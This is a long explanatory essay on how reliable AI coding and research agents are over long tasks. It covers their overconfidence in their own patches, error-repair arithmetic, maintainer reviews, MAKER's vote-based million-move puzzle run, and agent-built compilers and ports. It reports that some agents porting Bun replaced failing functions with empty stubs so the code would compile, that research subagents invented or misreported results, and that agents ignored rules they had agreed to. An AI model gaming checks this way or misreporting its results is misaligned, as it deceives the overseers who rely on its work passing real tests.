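Coding agents are overconfident about finished patches, the sets of changes they propose to a program. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had agents estimate, for each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the chance that a patch from the same model would succeed. The last column gives the chance that the agent rated a successful patch above a failed one; guessing would give 50%.

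| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Rated the successful patch higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

OpenAI found faults in this benchmark, so some of the failed patches may have been correct. But even if 30% of the tasks were broken and each had rejected a correct patch from GPT-5.2-Codex, its real success rate would be 65%, still below its prediction. The figures in the last column are a more serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to pick out its own bad patches, because lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't improve them. However, the judging agents could only read the code, and they might have done better if they could run it.

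Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of failed patches that they rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. On one task, an agent asked for an ordinary review approved a plausible one-line addition with 85% confidence. An agent asked to look for bugs noticed that another function would drop the new information before it reached the user, and gave the patch a 25% chance of success. Claude seemed to get better at telling good patches from bad ones, but GPT-5.2-Codex became more pessimistic about both.

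A second model can catch different mistakes, though the evidence for code and documents is limited. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 43% of them. Replacing one review with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 57%. But this combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study has a single author, and some of its records are incomplete.

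Training can also improve a model's checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and another model's, after practising this. Rahman and colleagues' small trained verifier, Scout, outperformed much larger general models. However, training a verifier requires examples that someone or something has already judged correctly.

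### What catching errors is worth

The multiplying-errors formula can include repair. Let e be the chance of a fatal error at each step and c the share of these errors that the agent catches and fixes before they do harm. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is then e(1 − c), and

success over n steps = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With an error rate of 2%, repair makes an enormous difference over 200 steps:

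| Share of errors caught and fixed | Error rate that remains | Success over 200 steps | Over 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | about 0% |
| Half | 1% | 13% | about 0% |
| Nine in ten | 0.2% | 67% | 2% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.02% | 96% | 67% |

Agents will therefore fail more often on longer tasks unless their checking improves, even if their error rate per step doesn't rise. To have an even chance of completing 200 steps, this agent must repair about 83% of its errors, and for 2,000 steps, about 98%.

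The value of c counts only errors that the agent both notices and fixes. In FeatureArc, agents noticed an inherited error in only about 5% of the stages after a failure and repaired it about two-thirds of the time, which would put c below 4%. That probably understates how often agents repair new errors, since they had presumably fixed the easier ones before the stage ended.

A second review helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If two reviews each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters, and success over 200 steps rises from 13% with one review to 37% with two. If both miss the same half, success stays at 13%. A model's preference for its own mistakes therefore limits how much a second review by the same model can help. Voting between several samples from one model also fails to remove an error that most of them contain.

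### What false alarms cost

The formula assumes that the checker never objects to correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models rejected correct code for not meeting requirements they had made up, or for its style, speed or handling of rounding. Song reports that in an earlier, unreviewed experiment, a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false alarms without finding more of the real errors.

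Suppose a checker catches nine in ten errors but also flags 5% of correct steps. In a 200-step task with four errors, it will raise three or four real alarms and about ten false ones. Each false alarm wastes time and may lead the agent to change something that was right. If one in five false alarms leads to a new mistake that nobody catches, the remaining error rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.2% per step, and success over 200 steps falls from 67% to 9%. If only one in twenty leads to such a mistake, success falls to 41%.

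A stricter checker is therefore not always better. Confirming each alarm first removes many of the false ones with little effort. For example, a suspected bug can be confirmed by writing a test that fails because of it. This works well for a wrong calculation, but it's much harder to confirm that code is badly organised or that an experiment doesn't answer the question.

### METR's maintainer study

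In March 2026, METR published a study of how often real projects would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug repairs. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers knew they were reviewing a mix of human and AI patches, but not which were which.

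The reviewers also judged 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted at the time, and approved only 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree and standards change, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches approved would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates (the share of patches that a maintainer would add to the project) were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Without it, the difference was about 35 points. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review. For the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This seems reasonable, because in a small check of 27 bugs, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

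Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't solve the reported problem. Some broke other code in the repository. Others worked but were too long, ignored the project's conventions or had other quality problems. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches rejected because they didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests, but many of the additional passes were patches that maintainers rejected for quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

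Some of the rejections were about more than small matters of taste. Even when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the adjusted scores were roughly half the automated scores.

METR's most important caveat is that the agents had only one attempt. A human programmer normally submits a patch, reads the maintainer's objections and revises it. Many of the agents' patches might have passed after one such round. The human fixes behind the 68% baseline had already been through this process, so METR was comparing finished human work with agents' first drafts. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review.

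The review was also artificial in ways that could favour either side. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the old human fixes. They were told to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that the study didn't include newer models available when it appeared, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Much stronger models have followed since, so the size of the gap may have changed.

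### Short patches and long ones

The original human fixes in this study were small, changing about 17 lines on average, so the study doesn't test long tasks. But METR converted its results into time horizons, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes with automatic scoring to about 8 minutes with maintainers' decisions. METR considers this large difference more reliable than either figure, because both depend on extending a curve beyond most of the data.

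An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested much larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as is.

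Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked their own tests for major parts of the work, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. One also had a bug in its core functionality that the maintainers' tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

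| | 2026 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the human solution | About 17 lines | Over 500 lines |
| Models | Five | One |
| Patches reviewed | 296 | 15 |
| Reviewers | Project maintainers | METR's staff |
| Did missing tests count against a patch? | No | Yes |
| Test-passing patches judged acceptable | A third to a half, before adjustment | None of four |

Longer patches may be more likely to fail review, because each added line gives a reviewer something else to object to. If every line had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a rejection, 92% of 17-line patches would pass, but only 8% of 500-line patches.

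The two studies can't confirm it, however. Even if long patches were approved as often as short ones, between a third and a half of the time, reviewers would reject all four between 6% and 20% of the time. The studies also differed in their models, projects, reviewers and rules. In the 2025 study, a patch failed if it had any of the listed problems, whereas the maintainers in the 2026 study made a single overall judgement. Together, the studies show that tests can overstate how much of an agent's work is ready to use, for both small and large changes. To measure the effect of length, the same maintainers would have to review short and long patches from the same model, in the same repositories and by the same rules.

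### Two research questions with no automatic check

Research often has no test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

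One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for analysing tables of data has become inaccurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credit for experiments.

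The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did none of the research engineering. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and argued that no detector based on the model's inner workings could do better than simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed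 that paper, called it "a huge leap" to draw this conclusion from a few failed attempts.

Multiplying errors don't explain this well, because the decisive mistakes came early and most of the later work was competent. The agents ran more experiments, checked their statistics and reported negative results honestly. In five cases, a subagent (another copy of the model working on part of the task) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the mistake every time. The agents could check a reported number against the experiment's records, but they had no record that would reveal they had chosen the wrong experiment.

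Each agent could send its draft to outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. The subagent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One of its objections was that failing with six hand-designed measures didn't prove that nothing would work. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started again with a better approach.

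Kirgis and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The subagent was also too generous, usually returning a "weak reject" for work that experts considered far below the standard. Both agents relied too heavily on an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. The reviewers caught many of the errors, but the agents didn't fix them, so c in the repair formula stayed low.

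The reviewers' accuracy is uncertain because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between generating and verifying research, which developers might use to train better research agents. But researchers would have to test the same reviewers on good papers too before trusting them to judge research.

The agents also managed the long project poorly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers hadn't met their own standard and they could check the budget at any time. They ignored rules about exploration time and page limits that they had acknowledged at the start. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction, and doubt that more time would have changed the result, since the agents weren't using the time and money they had.

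The failures weren't limited to one model or harness. In a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, the agent had similar problems, though it managed its budget badly in a different way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. It did find and use real data that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

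Two questions are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the study's leaders had already argued publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The study didn't include shorter versions of the same questions, so it can't show that the agents failed because the projects were long. It does show that an agent can keep its engineering working for six days and still spend most of that time on an approach it should have abandoned on the first day.

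## A million-move puzzle solved without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system using a small, cheap model solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error. In advance tests, the model got about one move in 450 wrong, so on its own it would almost certainly have failed within the first 3,000 moves. The system succeeded because it asked the model for each move several times and accepted an answer only once it had a clear lead over the others. This method works only if someone already knows how to divide the task into small steps and the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

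### The puzzle and earlier failures

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With two disks, the small one goes to the middle peg, the large one to the third, and then the small one on top of it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, because the player has to move all the smaller disks twice, first to the middle peg to free the largest disk and then back on top of it once it has reached the third. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

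Models had failed on much smaller puzzles when they had to write out all the moves in one answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study from Apple, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, although they had plenty of room left in their context. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten. A constant error rate could produce this pattern, because a model that gets between 1% and 2.5% of moves wrong will make its first mistake after 40 to 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is.

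The models seem to have known the method. In preliminary tests for *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), several leading models wrote short programs that solved the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Meyerson and colleagues accept that writing a program is the sensible way to solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably models can carry out a long series of steps. They picked this puzzle because they knew the right answer to every step and a single mistake would count as failure.

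### One move per call

Their system, MAKER, uses a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

This strategy works for any even number of disks. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the harness carries only these over to the next call.

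The harness discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. It also rejects a position in which a disk is missing or appears twice, but it doesn't check whether the move is legal. Long answers are a warning sign because a model that gets confused early tends to keep repeating the same reasoning. In one test, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. This left three candidates for what should have been the only legal move, and the model went back and forth between them until it reached the limit, which was 2,048 tokens at the time. Many harnesses would try to repair a malformed answer, but this one discards it because a new one costs about a tenth of a cent.

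Each remaining answer counts as a vote, and the harness keeps requesting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. When k is 3, voting ends after three answers if they are all the same, but a two-to-one split needs at least two more votes. Two answers count as the same only if they give exactly the same move and resulting position.

### How voting lowers the error rate

Let p be the chance that one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical. With k set to 2, the right answer might win through the sequence right, wrong, right, right, which has a probability of p³(1 − p). The mirror image, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, has a probability of (1 − p)³p. The first is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image, and the ratio is always the same, so for any k

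odds that the right answer wins = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ

When errors are rare, the chance that a wrong answer wins is therefore about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. For a model that is wrong 0.22% of the time, the odds on a single answer are about 450 to 1, and voting has the following effect:

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per move | Expected mistakes in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 455 | 2,307 | about 0% |
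| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes the manageable task about 450 times as long. For a 95% chance of success over s steps, the error rate per step can be at most about 1/(20s), which gives

k ≈ ln(20s) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up

Because the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, this model needs a lead of 2 for a thousand steps, 3 for a million and 4 for a billion. A model that is right 90% of the time needs leads of 5, 8 and 11 for the same lengths. One that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 42 for a million steps, or about 210 answers per step, so voting can make up for a poor model only by using many more answers.

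The method also depends on voting after every move. At 99.78% accuracy per move, a call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right 11% of the time, and a call that made 10,000 would do so about once in 3.7 billion attempts. With calls that long, the harness would almost never get two correct answers to match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, it rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

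### The million-move run

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of moves and projected the cost of a 95% chance of success. These are some of the estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*:

| Model | Wrong answers | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
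| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but not by enough to justify its higher price. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini because the service that ran gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, which makes sense when each call receives only the current position.

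MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. The first three votes settled the vast majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. A single run can't confirm the predicted 98.9% success rate, but even one success would have been practically impossible without voting.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg to the second. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model read the third peg's list backwards, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave the same wrong move but wrote the resulting position in two ways, which split their votes. If the harness had compared only the moves, the wrong move would have had a better chance of winning.

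Discarding suspicious answers helped most with shared mistakes of this kind. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. The researchers also counted the moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced no more than one or two such moves. The count was much higher when the harness accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones, and it fell when the harness discarded them.

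### Which causes of failure the design removes

Each call uses a short prompt, so the model doesn't have to search a long history. The prompt also omits the list of its earlier answers, which removes the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in the running sum. The position it receives has already won a vote, so it is very unlikely to contain an earlier mistake. In the repair formula, a three-vote lead has the same effect as catching and fixing 99.9995% of errors before the next step.

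Short prompts alone wouldn't have been enough to solve the million-move puzzle. With an error rate of 0.22% and no voting, GPT-4.1 mini would have a 50% chance of completing about 315 moves without an error. It would solve the eight-disk puzzle a little more than half the time and the nine-disk puzzle about a third of the time. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* began to fail on puzzles of about the same size, though they were different models and had to write the whole solution at once. Fresh contexts stop accuracy from declining, but voting accounts for nearly all of the increase from hundreds of moves to a million.

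### A known plan and a complete state

The experiment didn't test planning, because every prompt contained the strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the company whose lab led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning and generating ideas as the next step. The problem for the agents that wrote rejected research papers was planning. They carried out most of their experiments competently but had chosen the wrong approach.

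Meyerson and colleagues took a first step toward having agents plan, using multiplication problems. Agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other agents vote on the proposals. This repeats until the pieces are easy enough to solve directly. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is promising, but models have seen long multiplication many times in training, so it doesn't show that they could plan a solution to an unfamiliar problem.

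The method also works only if everything the next step depends on can be described briefly. In the puzzle, the description consists of three lists of disks and the previous move. Some household chores are nearly as easy to describe. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes one agent that explores a simulated house and tells a second that the egg is on the countertop, which is nearly all the second agent needs. In an online shop, the first agent has to summarise products, prices and options, and it may leave out a detail that would have decided the purchase. A half-finished program is even harder to summarise.

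Splitting up a task can hurt performance when the hand-overs add work but nothing useful. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites tests on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, where every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The paper argues that dividing strictly sequential work does more harm than good unless it brings in new information or abilities. The Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential, but its hand-overs are short and complete, and the harness can correct a mistake at each one.

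Counting votes is also much harder when right answers can take many forms. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so an exact comparison would count their patches as votes for different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but that model could also make mistakes. Letting models argue until they agree is even riskier. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves general debate out of its main theory because agents can send messages that are persuasive, confident and wrong.

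### When most samples share a mistake

Voting favours whatever answer the model gives most often. Suppose that on one step it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time. With a lead of three, one such step among a million would limit the run to a 23% chance of success, even if every other step were perfect.

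Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. At its measured error rate, it would make about 22 mistakes per test, so most of its errors clearly varied between tests. But the check could easily have missed a rare move that the model consistently got wrong. If one move in 100,000 were like this, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one, while the full puzzle would contain about ten.

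Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random and how much is systematic. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question or task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a coding agent passes half of a project's tests on average. If it always passes the same half, all its error is bias. If it passes each test in half of its runs, the error is half bias and half variance.

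The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on various combinations of science questions, questions about AI safety, and software repair. The share of error that came from variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems tend to take longer attempts, but the pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same problem, even though accuracy was similar. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same.

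Voting may therefore remove a larger share of the errors on long tasks than on short ones. But on the science questions, bias also increased with the length of the reasoning, though more slowly than variance, so voting would leave more errors on the harder questions. High variance doesn't guarantee that the right answer is the most common one. A model that guesses at random among four options gives highly variable answers, and voting can't improve them. METR's repeated runs don't show how often long tasks fail for systematic reasons either. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the two-hour tasks, but it could have made a different mistake each time.

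Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging over several attempts is impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually can't reset it and try again. Voting on an action before taking it avoids part of this problem. For example, an agent can draft a payment five times and send only the most common version. But the vote happens before the payment is sent, so it can't catch a mistake that only shows up in the result.

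To make errors more varied, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models. Rewording might well have helped at step 10,241, where the model misread a list. Using different models may help less than it seems, because research cited by Hägele and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they get larger, even when different companies built them. Neither method can supply information that nobody gave the models. If the owner of the web shop never says whether tax applies before or after a discount, most samples may make the same wrong guess, and requiring a larger lead would only make that guess more likely to win.

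## Large software projects: a C compiler and the port of Bun

In 2026, agents largely succeeded at two large software projects, writing a new C compiler and translating Bun, a popular programming tool, into another language. Agents can't vote on every step of a large program the way they did in the million-move puzzle, but both projects had an oracle, a trusted source of right answers that the agents could automatically check their work against. The agents made thousands of mistakes and repaired most of them. Many of the remaining faults were in behaviour that the checks didn't cover.

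### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language. Working without internet access, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

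That is about 50 lines of finished code per session, although the agents wrote more and later replaced some of it. The harness was a simple loop that opened a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session started with an empty context, so the new agent had to work out the state of the project from the code and from progress files that earlier agents had kept up to date. An agent stuck on a bug often wrote down the approaches that had failed, which could save the next agent from repeating them.

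The agents chose their own tasks. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement", and deleted the file when it finished. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, which stored the project's changes, forced the second to pick another. Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the design and writing documentation.

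He spent most of his effort on the tests and on how agents received the results. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the details in a log file, so the output didn't fill the agents' context. Agents would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell when its own change had broken something.

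### Finding bugs with a second compiler

The agents could easily work in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could take a different one. This stopped when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel was in effect a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the bug was among them, and the harness could narrow the search by recompiling some of them with GCC.

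*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler, lists 2,844 C files in a standard build of this kernel. Suppose 20 of them trigger bugs. If each agent tests a random twentieth of the files, about 142, it will find one of the 20 on average, usually not the same one as another agent. The agent could then isolate the faulty file in seven or eight builds by returning half of the suspect files to GCC each time. The oracle thus provided a check on the finished kernel and also split one huge task into many small ones that agents could work on separately.

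Some files worked individually but failed together, an example of integration risk. The 2,844 files form about four million pairs, too many to test one by one. Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps removing files from a failing set as long as the failure remains, until only the files that cause it are left.

### New features that broke old ones

Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests that blocked any change that broke existing code. He then tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking other parts of the compiler. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

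One of those limitations concerns the first stage of starting Linux on an x86 processor, which needs 16-bit code. The agents' compiler could produce this code, but the result was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this stage. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were also unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

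Carlini doesn't report how many changes caused regressions at each stage, so we can't tell how quickly regressions became more common as the program grew. Stricter tests can block a bad change, but the agent still has to work out how to make one that passes. If the design is poor enough, almost every repair could fail some test, and the project would stop progressing even though all the old tests still passed.

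### What outsiders found in the compiler

*CCC vs GCC* confirmed part of Carlini's claim within days. The new compiler processed all 2,844 kernel files without reporting an error, but the build then failed with about 40,000 linking errors. This doesn't contradict Carlini's result, because he had warned that the assembler and linker were buggy. However, anyone who reads only that the compiler "builds Linux" would expect the build to succeed. The example in the project's instructions also failed on some new Linux installations because the compiler couldn't find standard files.

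The same test compiled SQLite and ran 42 database operations. All the results were correct, but the new compiler's version took 2 hours 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds when GCC had compiled SQLite with its optimisations turned off. That is 737 times slower. One query took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047 and accounted for about 98% of the total time. Without that query, the new compiler's version would have been roughly ten times slower.

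The query may have been slow because a bug in the new compiler led SQLite to choose a much slower method that still gave the right answer. A test that compares only the answers would never reveal such a bug. *CCC vs GCC* instead attributes the slowness to inefficient code that makes each iteration of a loop about four times slower, which it says compounds over a billion iterations. But that would make the whole loop only about four times slower. GCC's version also finished in 0.047 seconds, too fast for any ordinary computer to complete a billion iterations, so it must have done far less work.

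John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, looked for miscompilations, where a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. Two of the group's tools, YARPGen and Csmith, generate random C programs. YARPGen can predict what each program should print, while Csmith's programs are checked by comparing the results from two compilers. Someone had already reported on GitHub that the agents' compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

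Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failure to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix it, with GCC and another established compiler for reference. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests overnight found no more miscompilations, and neither did a similar number of Csmith tests. Zero failures in 200,000 tests means the error rate on such programs is probably below 1 in 67,000. A small set of repairs was therefore enough to make the compiler work on code other than its original tests.

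However, Regehr describes the bugs as basic mistakes in interpreting C, and he expects more in the parts of the language that his tools don't cover. The compiler had these bugs even though it had reached a 99% pass rate on test suites and built a working version of Linux. GCC was available as a reference for correct behavior, but Carlini describes using it this way only on the kernel's files.

Opinions of the code are mixed. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed. Carlini calls the code's quality reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Regehr says the compiler isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers, mainly because it doesn't optimise.

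### Half a million lines of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes translating it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and recurring memory bugs, such as using memory after releasing it. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

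The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in about 50 workflows. In each workflow, agents repeatedly took items from a list, changed the code and had other agents review the changes. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The agents porting Bun started with far more than Carlini's agents had, because the program already existed. It had a working design, divided into 1,448 files that agents could translate one at a time, and they could settle almost any question about what the new version should do by checking what the old one did. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version without changes. On Linux there were about 60,000 tests, with 1.4 million individual checks. People had built all this over five years,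 so the 11 days don't show how long agents would need to create Bun from nothing.

### Two guides and a trial run

Before any code was translated, Sumner talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions in a file called PORTING.md. A workflow then examined how long each piece of stored data stayed in use, because Rust requires this information and Zig doesn't record it. Two agents reviewed each finding, and the results went into a shared table. Sumner read both PORTING.md and the table himself.

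These files reduced integration risk because they gave every agent the same rules for handling the data. They were also stored in the repository, so no agent could lose them through compaction.

Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in a separate context and saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. In one case, the new code gave a block of memory to a library that would need it later, then released the block immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error. Sumner doesn't say how many errors the reviewers caught or missed, so we can't calculate how much they contributed.

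At first, none of the translated code worked. The first attempt to compile it all together produced about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents. The project could recover from these errors because the compiler located each one, which gave the agents a list of small repairs. The agents then worked through failing tests in the same way. Two days after the full suite first ran on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

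### What the engineer did

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began interfering with one another by running Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the repository.

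More worryingly, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The later tests would probably have caught many of the empty functions, but only after other agents had built on them.

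He merged the new version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms. He had also checked that the tests were really running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

### The faults the tests missed

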